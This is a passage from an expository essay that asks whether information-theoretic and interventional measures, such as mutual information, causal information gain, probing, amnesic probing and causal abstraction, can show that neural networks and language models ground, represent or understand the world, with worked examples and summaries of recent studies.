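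These vectors are a better candidate for a piece of the world because the object affects them through light and a camera, without anyone having to name it. But the words in the dialogues still come from people discussing the pictures, so a positive gain shows that the network learned to match their words to visual patterns. Whether that is enough for reference depends on one's theory of reference.

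Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI*, raise a related doubt about Wu and colleagues' result. They suggest that the model's grounding may only be borrowed from the human language in its training text. Their own experiment uses no human text.

### Codes that two networks invent

Wu and Xiao had pairs of small networks, or agents, play a cooperative game of ten steps. Each agent has a private state with three possible values and a context with six. It sees its private state only at the start. The correct action depends on both agents' states, the agent's own context and the step number, so each agent needs to learn its partner's state. At each step it can send one of seven signals, including silence. The reward doesn't specify which signal should stand for which state. In the ten pairs trained from scratch, communication raised accuracy on the partner's state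 from 33% (chance) to 91%.

Their tests of whether a signal m is about its sender come with pass marks. For someone who already knows the sender's state s, the signal must carry almost no information about the sender's context c:

I(m;c|s) < 0.01 bits

This rules out a code in which the same signal means different things in different contexts. The signal must also carry more than 100 times as much information about the sender's state as about the partner's. A signal that identified the sender's state perfectly would carry log₂ 3 = 1.585 bits about it, so it could carry at most about 0.016 bits about the partner's state. Finally, when the researchers change only the sender's state, the sender's most common signal should usually change too.

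In all ten pairs, the signals carried far more information about the sender than about the partner. In contexts that the agents had never encountered in training, the averages were 0.144 and 0.004, a ratio of about 36 to 1, which would fall short of the hundredfold threshold. But with such a small denominator, the ratio is sensitive to small changes. The 0.004 had a spread of 0.005 across the ten pairs, and an average of 0.001 would have raised the ratio to 144.

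Good results on these tests were also to be expected. An agent knows its own state from the start but can learn its partner's state only from the partner's signals. The partner gains nothing from being told its own state. Wu and Xiao themselves say that this outcome can be predicted from the structure of the task.

Passing these tests shows that a signal depends on the sender's state and not on the partner's state or the context, but it doesn't show that the signal refers to anything. Dretske's thermometer, which carries information only about its own room, would pass similar tests.

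The tests also don't measure which signal stands for which state, because renaming the signals leaves mutual information unchanged. Each pair of agents developed its own code, so the first signal from an agent's trained partner raised the probability the agent gave to the correct state from 0.334 to 0.803, while a signal from an agent in another pair raised it by only 0.001 on average. In 51 of the 90 combinations of agents from different pairs, communication made performance worse than silence, because the receiver decoded the signals with the wrong code. Two such agents could both pass every test and still misunderstand each other. What a signal stands for in this game depends on the pair's shared history and on how the receiver uses the signal, and the pass marks measure neither.

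Having the information didn't guarantee success either. After a few signals in an unfamiliar context, a probe could still read the partner's state perfectly from the receiver's internal state. But the receivers chose the right action only 33% of the time, because they had never learned to combine a state with those contexts.

### Right explanations and wrong actions

*Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (Chacón Sartori, 2026) reports a similar split in a large language model. In this paper, an explanation counts as grounded if it matches the changes the researcher can observe. Claude Opus 4.5 gave a compiler hints to make small programs run faster and, in a separate task, adjusted the training settings of a small image classifier. In each round of both tasks, it received measurements, stated what was holding performance back, chose one change and received the result.

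| Task | Change improved performance | Explanation matched measurements | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiler hints | 72% | 41% | +31 points |
| Training settings | 60% | 90% | −30 points |

For one program, Claude proposed a change meant to reduce cache misses, which force a processor to fetch data from slower memory. The program ran up to 1.3% faster, but the miss rate stayed close to 22.17%. In the other task, Claude correctly identified a new training algorithm as the cause of unstable learning, but after the remedy it chose, the classifier's error on validation images rose from 0.77 to 1.17.

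The two explanations in these examples weren't equally difficult. The one about cache misses predicted a change that hadn't happened yet, while the one about unstable learning described a spike already visible in the measurements.

Chacón Sartori attributes the reversal to observability, meaning how much the measurements O reveal about the true causes C, and defines an "Observability Gap":

Gap = 1 − I(O;C)/H(C)

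In the rainy town, where the state carries 0.531 of the weather's 1 bit, the gap would be 0.469 bits. But Chacón Sartori doesn't calculate the gap for either task, and instead classifies the compiler task as low in observability and the training task as high. The tasks also differ in other ways, such as the number of changes available (12 against 24). Chacón Sartori accepts that the experiment doesn't prove observability causes the reversal.

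The compiler result may also depend on the setup. When Chacón Sartori varied how many past rounds the model could see, average action success was 33% at the best setting, far below 72%. If 41% of the explanations had still matched the measurements, the gap would have been about −8 points, with no reversal.

The study measures whether explanations are accurate, which requires assuming what the model's words refer to. For example, checking a claim about cache misses against the cache-miss counter requires assuming that the model's words refer to cache misses.

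### Auditing a claim of grounding

Quigley and Maynard (2026), in *A Framework for Auditing Grounding Claims*, propose a way to make such assumptions explicit. An auditor first declares which symbols are at issue, what each is supposed to mean, how to measure errors and how large an error is acceptable. The audit then applies these criteria:

| Criterion | What it requires | What it forbids |
|---|---|---|
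| Authenticity | The mechanism that links symbols to meanings belongs to the system. In the strong form, the system's own learning or evolution produced it. | Crediting the system with an interpretation that the auditor supplied |
| Preservation | Single symbols mean what the standard says. | Errors on single symbols above the declared limit |
| Correlational faithfulness | Combinations of symbols mean what the standard says. | Errors on combinations above the declared limit |
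| Etiological faithfulness | The mechanism contributes to success now, and the process that produced the system kept it for that reason. | Mechanisms that don't help, or that survived only for some other reason |
| Robustness | Meanings stay stable under declared disturbances. | Larger shifts in meaning than the auditor allows |
| Compositionality | Combinations follow from their parts by a declared rule, and new combinations work too. | Success only on familiar combinations |

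Their main example is an agent that moves around a grid in response to commands such as RED WEST, which means one unit west of the red landmark. The agent's interpretation of each single word was off by at most 0.098 units. A command succeeded if the agent came within 0.5 units of the target, but on RED WEST, a combination it had not seen in training, it missed by 0.580. Adding its own interpretations of RED and WEST would have given a point within the limit. The audit therefore traces the error to how the agent combined the words. The overall success rate, seven commands out of eight, would not show this.

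The two kinds of faithfulness separate a correlation from a connection with the right causal history. A system can satisfy the correlational criterion through a shortcut, as long as its interpretations agree with the standard. For the etiological one, switching off the mechanism M has to lower the success rate by at least a declared margin η:

average of [P(success | M on) − P(success | M off)] ≥ η

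In the grid, switching off the agent's processing of everything after the first word eliminated all seven successes, a drop of 0.875 against a margin of 0.10. Because this intervention was on the finished agent, it can't show why training kept the mechanism. Quigley and Maynard therefore leave the historical half of the criterion "uncertified", both for the agent and for their other example, a set of word vectors. They suggest investigating the history by retraining systems with altered rewards. They also warn that gradient descent calculates changes instead of choosing among variants, so treating it as selection requires an argument.

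### The transcript experiment under audit

Wu and colleagues' transcript experiment does well on authenticity. The network started from random values, so its own training produced the link, and the researchers used the network's predictions instead of adding a probe. The photograph version has a better claim to contact with the world, but its vision network came from elsewhere. This limits the verdict to the weak form unless the auditor counts the vision network's training as part of the system's history.

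The gain alone can't establish preservation, because it doesn't measure errors against a declared limit. At the end of training, the intact network's surprisal averaged 4.77, so it typically gave the correct word a probability below 4%, even if the figure is in bits. That isn't necessarily a failure, since many other words could follow "I love this", but an auditor would have to define failure in advance. The test also covers only single nouns, so it provides no evidence about combinations.

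Zeroing the aggregate heads gives evidence that they contribute to the network's predictions now, but it doesn't show why training kept them. Quigley and Maynard discuss a parallel case, a mechanism for working out which expressions in a text refer to the same thing. If researchers found this mechanism, watched it emerge during training and showed that removing it lowers accuracy, they would establish that the model learned it and uses it, but not why training kept it.

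The history would be easier to certify if success means predicting the spoken word "book" after a note about a book than if it means keeping track of real books. Training rewarded almost exactly that prediction, but certifying it would establish a link between two sets of tokens. Training rewarded keeping track of real books only so far as the notes and the speech reflected them.

Wu and Xiao ran a control that could help. In one version of their game, each agent also received an echo of its own last signal, which random noise sometimes changed. The agents learned to speak when the echo was wrong, and forcing a mismatch between the echo and the signal raised their probability of speaking by 23 percentage points. Wu and Xiao then trained new agents whose echo came from a different round of the game, so it had the same statistics but carried no information about the current round. These agents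 communicated about as well as the others, but their response to a mismatch was practically zero. Before seeing the results, the researchers had decided to treat an effect as no evidence of the mechanism only if it was at most a fifth of the original.

For the transcripts, the equivalent would be to train a network on notes shuffled among conversations. If aggregate heads still formed, the match between scenes and speech couldn't explain them.

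## Do these measures only rename correlation?

Shuffling the notes would show whether the aggregate heads depend on a correlation between scenes and speech. A sceptic could accept that they do and still ask why anyone should call that correlation grounding.

The same question arises for every measure built on mutual information, which depends only on how often the values of two variables occur together. It is symmetric, and it is positive whenever two variables are dependent, which is common. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) argues that if mental representation is a matter of carrying information, language models face no special barrier to representing the world. By that standard, tree rings face no special barrier to representing rainfall, since their widths carry information about it.

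The strongest form of the objection is that "understanding" is just a new name for a quantity that already had one. Suppose a researcher finds that a network's state carries 0.531 bits about the weather. Anyone can work out from this how much the state would shorten a record of the weather. If the researcher adds that the network therefore understands the weather, nobody can predict anything more than they could before.

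This objection combines three complaints. Two variables can be correlated because they share a cause, even if neither affects the other. A network can carry information that it never uses. And a system that understands a subject or refers to a thing can still be wrong about it, which isn't possible for a correlation of any strength.

### The barometer and the storm

Low air pressure moves a barometer's needle and also brings storms. Suppose the pressure on a stormy coast is low on half of all days. The needle reads "low" on 90% of low-pressure days and 10% of other days. Storms occur on the same percentages of those days, and the needle's errors are independent of them. The needle correctly indicates whether there is a storm on 82% of days and carries 0.320 bits of information about storms, the same figures as for the noisy copy of the rain state.

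Now suppose someone tosses a coin each morning to decide where to set the needle by hand. Storms still come on half of all days, whichever way the needle points, so its position carries 0 bits of information about storms.

| | Bits about the storm when someone observes it | Bits about the storm when someone sets it at random |
|---|---|---|
| Needle | 0.320 | 0 |
| Air pressure | 0.531 | 0.531 |

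The right-hand column gives the information under intervention, which is the mutual information between a randomly chosen setting and what follows. Nobody can set the air pressure over a coast, so the intervention in that case is hypothetical. *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation* (2026) gives the extreme case, in which one coin toss determines two variables. Observing either variable gives 1 bit of information about the other, but setting it gives 0 bits.

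Simoes, Dastani and van Ommen (2023), in *Causal Entropy and Information Gain for Measuring Causal Control*, define a similar quantity, the causal information gain:

I_c(Y|do(X)) = H(Y) − H_c(Y|do(X))

Here H_c is the average entropy left in Y after someone sets X. In their example, an ice-cream shop's sales depend on the temperature and on advertising, and warm weather also leads more people to wear shorts. The number of people in shorts carries about 0.56 bits about sales, and advertising carries 0.41. A shopkeeper who relied on mutual information to raise sales would therefore choose handing out shorts over advertising. The causal information gain is 0 for shorts and still 0.41 for advertising. Causal information gain also has a direction, unlike mutual information. If setting X changes the entropy of Y, setting Y cannot change the entropy of X, at least in systems without feedback loops.

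The gain compares only amounts of uncertainty, so it can miss a causal effect. Suppose a lever normally stays in one position, where a lamp shines red nine times in ten and green otherwise. Moving the lever to its other position reverses those odds. The lamp's colour has an entropy of 0.469 bits in both positions, so the gain is zero, although the lever clearly affects the lamp. The mutual information between a randomly chosen lever position and the colour is 0.531 bits. *The Causal Information Bottleneck and Optimal Causal Variable Abstractions* (2024) notes that the gain can be negative when intervening makes an outcome less predictable than usual.

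The difference between observing and intervening matters because understanding includes being able to answer Woodward's "What if things had been different?" questions. Suppose two programs predict storms from a barometer's needle, but one treats the needle as a sign of low pressure and the other treats it as the cause of the storm. As long as nobody touches the barometer, their predictions are identical and carry the same information about the weather. If someone asks whether jamming the needle would prevent a storm, only the first program correctly answers no.

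*The Causal Description Gap* (Emadi, 2026) measures in bits how much observation can leave out. A small version of one of its constructions has 21 variables, each 0 or 1. The first is a coin toss, and ten more, the A variables, copy it. Each of the last ten, the B variables, is 1 if the coin toss and every A variable connected to it are 1, and 0 otherwise. There are 100 possible connections between the A and B variables, but if nobody interferes, all 21 variables always have the same value, whichever connections exist. Observation therefore cannot distinguish between the 2¹⁰⁰ possible systems. Setting an A variable to 0 reveals its connections, because the B variables connected to it are then always 0, while the others still match the coin toss.

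Someone who has observed the system forever would therefore need about 100 more bits to state what interventions do. If every set of connections is equally likely, no method that uses only observation can identify the right one with probability above 2⁻¹⁰⁰. Ten experiments, one for each A variable, are enough to identify it. In general, the missing information can grow with the square of the number of variables.

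This is a worst case. If the sources of noise are independent and every combination of values sometimes occurs, then someone who also knows which variables directly affect which needs at most a fixed number of extra bits. The theorem rules out inferring causal knowledge from a joint distribution without further assumptions. It doesn't show that language models can't learn about causes. Much of what people write describes interventions, including what happened when somebody jammed a needle, so a model trained on text learns from more than passive observation of the weather.

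### Information that does no work

A barometer in a locked room carries information about the air pressure, but nobody uses its reading. A model's internal states can likewise carry information that the model doesn't use. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) distinguishes between the claim that a feature is readable from a model's states and the claim that the model's later computation uses it.

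In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only past-tense sentences, so tense could not help with the task. They then used a probe to distinguish past from present tense in other sentences, where guessing would give 50% accuracy. For one type of network, the probe's accuracy was 82.8% after past-tense training and 82.9% after training on a mixed-tense sample of the same size.

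Much of this information came from pretrained word vectors. When the networks started from random word vectors, the two figures fell to 63.1% and 63.8%, still above chance. In an artificial version, networks judged whether two strings of letters began with the same letter, and the researchers inserted a "c" later in half of the strings at random. Probes detected the "c" well above chance. They did worse on smaller networks, which suggests that networks with spare capacity retain information that the task doesn't require.

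In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether BERT uses a property by removing information about it. They trained a linear probe for the property on BERT's final states, deleted the direction the probe used, and trained another probe on what was left, repeating this until no linear probe could beat guessing the most common label. They then measured how often BERT still predicted the right word, and compared this with the result of deleting the same number of random directions.

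| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Words right before (%) | Words right after removal (%) | Words right after random removal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 92.3 | 94.1 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entities | 93.5 | 94.0 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 94.0 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 94.0 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Probes could decode both part of speech and phrase boundaries, but removing part of speech did great damage while removing phrase boundaries did none. Elazar and colleagues found no significant relation between a probe's accuracy and the damage from removal across the six properties they tested.

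Information can only be called "unused" at a particular place in the network and for a particular task. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may process phrase boundaries in layers before the point where they removed that information. This test also gave BERT the word it had to predict. When they hid the word, as in BERT's training, accuracy fell from 57.7% to 56.9% without information about phrase starts and to 56.2% without information about phrase ends, slightly more than after random removal.

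### Editing what a probe can read

Researchers can also replace information and see whether the model's behaviour changes to match. Cheng and Zhang (2026), in *Single-Position Intervention Fails*, gave Llama-3.2-3B five worked examples of a simple task, such as turning "cat" into "CAT", followed by a new word. A probe on the model's state at the last token of the examples could identify the prompt's task, out of eight, with 100% accuracy. Cheng and Zhang then replaced that state with the average state from prompts for a different task. The model never switched tasks, whichever of its 28 layers they edited.

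Further tests suggest that the model does use this information but stores it in more than one place. Setting the state at that position to zero in a middle layer left the model 100% accurate, so it didn't need that copy. When Cheng and Zhang replaced the states at every token of the examples in layer 8, the model switched from repeating words to capitalising them in 96% of 50 trials. A null result from editing one position is therefore weak evidence that a model doesn't use a piece of information, because the model may be using a copy at another position.

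Their experiment also casts doubt on whether the probe had detected the abstract task. Across all 56 ordered pairs of tasks, replacing the states at the examples' answers produced a switch only 16.7% of the time on average, and only seven pairs reached 50%. Transfer between capitalising a word and capitalising it and adding a full stop was 0%. Cheng and Zhang conclude that the states encode a template for the answer's format rather than the abstract task. A probe that only has to tell eight tasks apart could score 100% by recognising these formats.

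Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, tracked readability and influence in six sizes of the Pythia language model, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight points in training and on four kinds of task. By training step 1,000, a probe could almost perfectly separate the two values of a target variable at every size. The model's own answers took much longer to reflect the variable. In the largest model, the chance that a random positive case outscored a random negative one rose from 52% to 91% by the end of training.

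To test influence, Xun pushed the state along the direction the probe reads and compared the effect with pushes of equal size in random directions. The push had no detectable effect in 43 of the 48 combinations of model size and training stage. It moved the answer the wrong way in four, all within the first 2,000 steps. It helped only in the largest model at step 8,000, and that effect was gone by step 16,000. About two of the 48 combinations would cross Xun's threshold by chance.

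According to the paper's subtitle, representations become readable before they become causal, but the results barely show them becoming causal. On average, no push changed the odds of the correct answer against its closest alternative by more than about 1.6%. Xun fixed the analysis in advance, and the results didn't settle either of the two main hypotheses about when influence begins. Repeating the experiment on two sizes of OLMo-2 gave weaker results in the same direction.

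A failed push also doesn't prove that the network ignores the variable, because the best direction for reading a variable can differ from the direction that later layers respond to. Suppose a state consists of two numbers. The first is a weather signal plus static, and the second is the static alone. A probe gets a clean signal by subtracting the second from the first, but the next layer adds them. A push along the probe's direction raises the first number and lowers the second by the same amount, so the sum doesn't change, even though the next layer uses the weather signal.

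*Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (Truong, 2026) studies how a network will respond to further training rather than its current answers. Truong trained small transformers to add numbers modulo 97, briefly tripled the strength of weight decay (a pressure towards smaller parameters), and measured how this changed the error 500 steps later. On fresh training runs, 93% of the relevant variation came from differences between the saved networks and only 7% from chance in how training continued. A network's response after 500 steps is therefore a stable property of the network.

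Fifteen measurements of a network's weights, internal states and training gradients contained information about this response that its weight size and current error did not. Within a training run, predictions based on these measurements correlated with the actual responses at 0.33 to 0.46. Truong then used the measurements to match networks from different runs that should respond alike. This reduced the difference in response by 16.1% compared with matching on weight size and error alone. But a placebo that shuffled the extra information between runs did at least as well in 30 of 100 trials.

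Truong's explanation is that a response can be predictable from a set of measurements even if most of the distance between two networks comes from measurements unrelated to the response. The test could have missed a weak effect, because it reliably detected a deliberately added signal only when that signal was almost eight times as strong as the measured one. Still, the result is a reason not to conclude that two systems are in the same state just because a probe finds the same kind of information in both.

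A probe can also find a target by elimination. *Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) looked for traces of the path a language model had not chosen in small worlds described in text. In one version, a probe that could recognise the chosen option could work out the unchosen one without the model representing it. Sion then built pairs of worlds in which the choice and the vectors for the remaining options were identical but a different unchosen path continued. The probe got 52.1% right, not significantly better than the 50% expected from guessing. A failed probe only limits what that probe could have found, so Sion doesn't conclude that the model represents no alternatives.

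### Requiring use and the possibility of error

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, accepts that information alone is not enough for representation and adds two requirements. On this account, a pattern of internal states represents a property if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information to perform a task, and a state could in principle misrepresent the property.

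A successful probe establishes the first. To test use, Harding asks for an edit a that makes every plausible probe g for the property Z less certain about the state h, while probes for any other property Y give nearly the same predictions as before:

H(g_Z(a(h))) > H(g_Z(h)) and KL(g_Y(h)‖g_Y(a(h))) ≈ 0

The model's output must then get worse in the expected way. Suppose a model has to continue "the man with the children" and gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If an edit that removes information about singular and plural changes this to 50% each, the result shows that the model used that information. If the edit instead leads to "was" at 99% and "were" at 1%, it has changed the tense of the output but not the number.

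A researcher tests for misrepresentation by editing the state towards the true value and checking whether the output improves. In Harding's example, BERT wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" ungrammatical, perhaps because it has taken "waltzes" for a verb. If so, moving the state towards "noun", and changing nothing else, should make BERT more likely to accept the sentence.

That prediction could turn out false, so a claim that meets all three of Harding's requirements does more than rename a correlation. We can use it to predict which edits will damage which answers and which edits will repair them. We could not infer this from the mutual information between states and labels, however high it was.

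The use requirement answers the complaint that a system may carry information it doesn't use, as long as researchers test for use well. Cheng and Zhang's results show that an edit has to reach every copy of the information. Harding acknowledges that nobody can train every plausible probe or check every other property, so the evidence comes in degrees. Harding leaves open which probes count as plausible, and that choice matters because intervention tests can become too easy to pass if there are no limits on how states map onto properties.

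Harding's tests only partly answer the complaint about common causes. Editing a state shows how it affects the output, but not what it responds to in the world. Suppose a program stores the position of the barometer's needle and uses it to predict storms. The program's only information about storms is the needle's position, so no edit can remove information about one and keep information about the other. Strictly applied, the test therefore can't show whether the state represents the needle or the storm. To find out what drives the state, someone has to move the needle and check whether the state changes.

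Harding provides a standard for error, but the researcher sets it by choosing both the property and the task. The animal shelter's camera had a state, C, that switched on for cats and for dogs that look like cats. If the task is to open a door only for cats, C is in error whenever it switches on for a cat-like dog, and correcting it improves the result. None of those activations are errors if the task is to open the door for anything that looks like a cat. Harding deliberately fixes the task to avoid the dispute over grounding. This is enough for an engineer who wants to explain a failure, but not for someone who thinks a standard of error must belong to the system itself.

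### Must a representation be able to misrepresent?

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, keeps most of Harding's account but rejects the third requirement. Yetman holds that a state represents a feature if it carries information about the feature, the system can exploit this information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal role in the mechanism behind that behaviour.

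These conditions deal with the charge that everything represents everything. A map of Toronto carries information about the ink available where someone printed it, but it doesn't represent the ink for a person finding their way, because nothing they do with the map is related to ink. The conditions also give representation a direction. Yetman notes that the symmetry of mutual information would be a problem if representing something only meant carrying information about it, but the map guides behaviour related to the city, not the other way round.

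Yetman objects to the third requirement because accuracy alone explains neither success nor failure. Harding wants representation to explain success and misrepresentation to explain failure. But someone who holds an accurate map the wrong way round against the compass will reliably fail, and a driver who stays on the highways will succeed with a map that gets only the highways right.

The examples show that a correct representation doesn't guarantee success, but they don't show that something could be a representation without being able to be wrong. The second example depends on the opposite, because the map can show the side streets wrongly only if there is a way it is supposed to show them. Yetman also objects that knowledge is a kind of representation that can't be false. But a belief that counts as knowledge would have been false in other circumstances, and Harding requires only that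 misrepresentation be possible in principle.

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) also finds the third requirement redundant, but for the narrower purpose of deciding when a state counts as a belief. The paper requires accuracy, coherence, uniformity across subjects, and use. Dropping the third requirement loses little here, because a belief is supposed to be true and so can already be wrong.

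Yetman's broader account includes no such standard. It answers the complaint about idle information by requiring a causal role, but it does not answer the complaint about error. The camera's state enables robust behaviour related to cats, and it equally enables robust behaviour related to animals that look like cats. The four conditions do not determine which behaviour counts. Yetman would have to settle this question in deciding whether language models represent the world or only features of text, but explicitly stays neutral on that issue.

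Yetman's account improves on Harding's in one respect. Harding ties each representation to a particular task, while Yetman allows one representation to serve many. A map of Toronto, for example, helps explain how its owner gets from any place in the city to any other. An account that covers more tasks predicts more, so critics have more chances to prove it wrong.

### Correlations that survive change

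Another reply is that the word "correlation" is accurate but is not a criticism. On this view, understanding a subject just means having correlations that hold up in new conditions and can be used to control what happens.

Yetman describes a 2022 experiment by Patel and Pavlick that tested whether a correlation extends to new cases. They showed a GPT model 60 colour codes with their names, all from one part of the spectrum. When the model then named colours from another part, the right name was among its three most likely answers 34% of the time. Patel and Pavlick also rotated the codes, so that each name had a new code but the distances between colours stayed the same. The model scored 36% with the rotated codes and 13% with randomly shuffled ones.

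A memorised list of codes can't explain the model's success with the rotated ones. The model must have used the relations between colours and applied them to a system of codes it had probably never seen. The same result also limits what this evidence can show about reference, because the model did just as well when the codes no longer stood for their usual colours.

However, a correlation that survives new conditions may still come from a common cause. The link between the needle and the storm would survive a move to another coast, season or century, and would fail only if somebody interfered with the needle. *The Information-Theoretic Imperative* (2025), which favours explaining intelligence through compression, concedes that regularities that survive change correspond to causal mechanisms only if the changes are varied enough to break up misleading correlations and affect parts of the environment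 separately. Otherwise, the regularity may come from a stable common cause. Whether the changes meet these conditions depends on the environment, and information theory can't establish it.

Requiring a system to control outcomes is a stronger demand, and it does answer the objection about common causes. Nobody can prevent a storm by turning a barometer's needle, so a system that treats the needle as a cause will fail. A system that reliably brings about the results it aims for in altered conditions must also be using its information, though this doesn't show which internal states are responsible. But understanding then has to be measured by information under intervention, which requires experiments, rather than by mutual information from observation.

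Even information under intervention does not determine what counts as an error. One thermostat might switch the heating on whenever the room is cold, and another, with its wires swapped, whenever the room is warm. In both, setting the room's temperature determines whether the heating is on, so the information under intervention is the same. The swapped thermostat is wrong only because people want a comfortable room. *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation* notes that inverting a system's response in its own model likewise preserves every mutual information but reverses how the response relates to the task.

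The working thermostat also shows that control alone is a weak test of understanding. It keeps the temperature steady through winter storms and open windows, but it captures only one dependency, between a reading and a switch. To count as understanding heating, a system would need to handle a much wider range of changes, such as a broken boiler or a sensor placed next to a lamp.

Some questions about what would have happened remain open even after every experiment. Suppose one device lights a lamp whenever a hidden coin lands heads, regardless of its switch. Another lights the lamp on heads if the switch is down and on tails if the switch is up. In both devices, the lamp lights half the time however we set the switch, so we can't tell them apart by experimenting on the switch and the lamp. Suppose the switch was up and the lamp lit. If the switch had been down on that same toss, the lamp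 would still have lit in the first device but not in the second.

With ten such devices, someone who knew the result of every possible experiment on the switches and lamps would still lack 10 bits about what would have happened, because that depends on how the devices work inside. Emadi proves that in other systems this gap, too, can grow with the square of the number of variables.

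## When could a claim about measured understanding be proved wrong?

A claim about which of the two lamp devices someone has cannot be tested by working the switch. Most claims about measured understanding are not untestable in that strict sense, but many are so loose that almost any result would fit them. One example is the claim that a network understands the weather because its internal state carries information about the weather. That claim leaves open which part of the network and which weather it covers, what reads the state, how many bits are enough, and how anyone would know that the network understood.

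### Choosing after the results are in

Say one part of a network is on for five out of ten days, and a researcher wants to know what it represents. The researcher compares it with 1,000 yes-or-no records, such as whether the price of eggs rose, none of which has anything to do with the network. If each record is like ten tosses of a fair coin, it matches the network on all ten days, or is its exact opposite, with probability 2/1,024. The chance that at least one record does so is

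1 − (1 − 2/1,024)^1,000 = 86%

That record and the network share a full bit of information on those ten days. If the researcher had named a single record beforehand, the probability of this happening by chance would have been 0.2%. The researcher therefore has to name the variables and data before anyone looks, or test the claim on new days.

It also has to name the observer, since someone who picks the probe afterwards can choose the result, as with the newspaper's encrypted forecast.

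Researchers have the same freedom when they use interventions. Under an approach called causal abstraction, a network implements an algorithm if changing parts of the network's internal state has the same effects as changing the algorithm's variables. To compare the two, researchers need a map from states to variables. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) asked what happens if any invertible map is allowed.

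In one of their tasks, the network completes a sentence in which Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi then gives it to someone, so the next word should be "Juana". A simple algorithm for this task records in one inner variable whether the giver was named first or second, then answers with the other name. To test whether a network works this way, researchers run it on two sentences, use the map to find the part of its state that stands for the variable, and move that part from one run to the other. A trial counts as a success if the network then gives the answer the algorithm would give after the same change.

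Sutter and colleagues prove that, under five assumptions, a perfect map exists between any network and any algorithm for the same task. The inputs are at most countably many, every input has its own state in each layer, and every output is reachable from some state in each layer. The layers also have room for the algorithm's steps in the right order, and the network solves the task. Since each input has its own state, an unrestricted map can work like a lookup table, sending every altered combination to some state from which the network happens to produce the required answer.

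In their experiments, this happened even without the last assumption. They used Pythia language models of four sizes, and only the two larger ones learned the task. A flexible map, itself a small neural network, scored 100% on random, untrained models of every size. The two smaller models scored lower after training than before. With the largest model, the most flexible map was nearly perfect throughout training, although the model began to do the task only around step 3,000. Linear maps came close to perfect only once training had finished.

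If even a random network passes a test, the test can't count against the claim that a trained network implements the algorithm. One remedy is to allow only linear maps. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes that nobody has yet found a pretrained large language model that represents a causal variable non-linearly, though small networks trained to repeat sequences do use non-linear representations. But allowing only linear maps doesn't fully solve the problem, because Sutter and colleagues found that some scored higher than the network's own accuracy on the task.

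A better remedy is to test the map on new cases. Sutter and colleagues fitted a flexible map on some names and found that it failed on others. The test is fair because the algorithm's variable does not depend on who the people are. A map that works only for the names it was fitted on has memorised how to produce the right answers from them.

### What a copying machine would score

The claim that a state carries *some* information is nearly impossible to refute, because mutual information is zero only if two variables are exactly independent. A testable claim needs a number or a ranking, such as Wu and Xiao's limit of 0.01 bits on the information a signal could carry about its sender's context.

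A score alone isn't enough to show understanding if a system that obviously understands nothing can match it. For example, if the measure is how much of a sentence a system keeps, a program that only copies the sentence gets a perfect score.

One claim that could be proved wrong is that a linear probe predicts how a story ends at least 0.2 bits better from a trained network's states than from an untrained network's states or a plain copy of the text. The claim fails if the probe does as well with the untrained network, which would mean that training hadn't helped, or with the copy, which would mean that the network had done nothing useful with the words. These controls don't establish understanding, but without them a network with no understanding could get a high score.

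### How many bits can a sample certify?

A threshold is useless if nobody can tell whether a system has reached it. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, prove a limit on what samples can guarantee. Their theorem covers any method that takes N pairs of observations and returns a lower bound on mutual information, provided that the bound is right at least 99% of the time whatever distribution the data come from. If N is at least 50, then with probability at least 96% the method returns no more than

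2 ln N + 5

nats, a unit equal to about 1.44 bits. For a million samples, this is about 47 bits, even if the true mutual information is in the thousands. In a narrower setting, where a researcher knows the joint distribution but can only sample the two variables separately, the limit is log₂ N bits, or about 20 for a million samples.

The limit exists because a sample can't show how many rare possibilities it has missed. Suppose a million sentences sampled from a source are all different. The source might have far more than 100 trillion possible sentences, but a source with only 100 trillion equally likely ones would also produce a million different sentences 99.5% of the time, and its entropy is 46.5 bits. A cautious method therefore can't guarantee from this sample that an internal state carries more than 46.5 bits of information about a sentence.

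This makes some claims about language models impossible to certify from samples alone. At Zhong and colleagues' estimate of 3.69 bits per token, a 20-token sentence has about 74 bits. Guaranteeing that a state keeps all 74 bits would take at least ten billion sentences. The estimate could also be too high, because it comes from a language model's surprisal, and a better model might predict the stories better. McAllester and Stratos remark that a lower bound on entropy would amount to proving that no superintelligence could find further patterns in the data.

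Several assumptions rescue measurement. The simplest is that the variables have few possible values. *Confidence Intervals for the Mutual Information* (2013) gives guaranteed intervals for two variables with known numbers of values, M₁ and M₂. It uses the sample size

n = (2/ε²) ln[(2^(M₁M₂) − 2)/α]

With n samples, the observed frequencies differ from the true probabilities by no more than ε in total, with confidence 1 − α. In the rainy town, where the state and the weather each have two values, 1,127 days are enough for ε = 0.1 and 95% confidence. For two variables with 50,000 values each, the formula requires about 350 billion samples for the same ε and confidence.

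Researchers can also generate the data themselves, so they know its entropy. For example, they could feed a network random 200-bit strings and train a decoder to use the network's state to assign probabilities to strings. Suppose the decoder's surprisal averages 20 bits on a million fresh strings and can never exceed 400. A standard bound that McAllester and Stratos use puts the true average within 0.65 bits of the measured one with 99% confidence. The state then carries at least 179 bits about the string, far above the limit for an unknown source.

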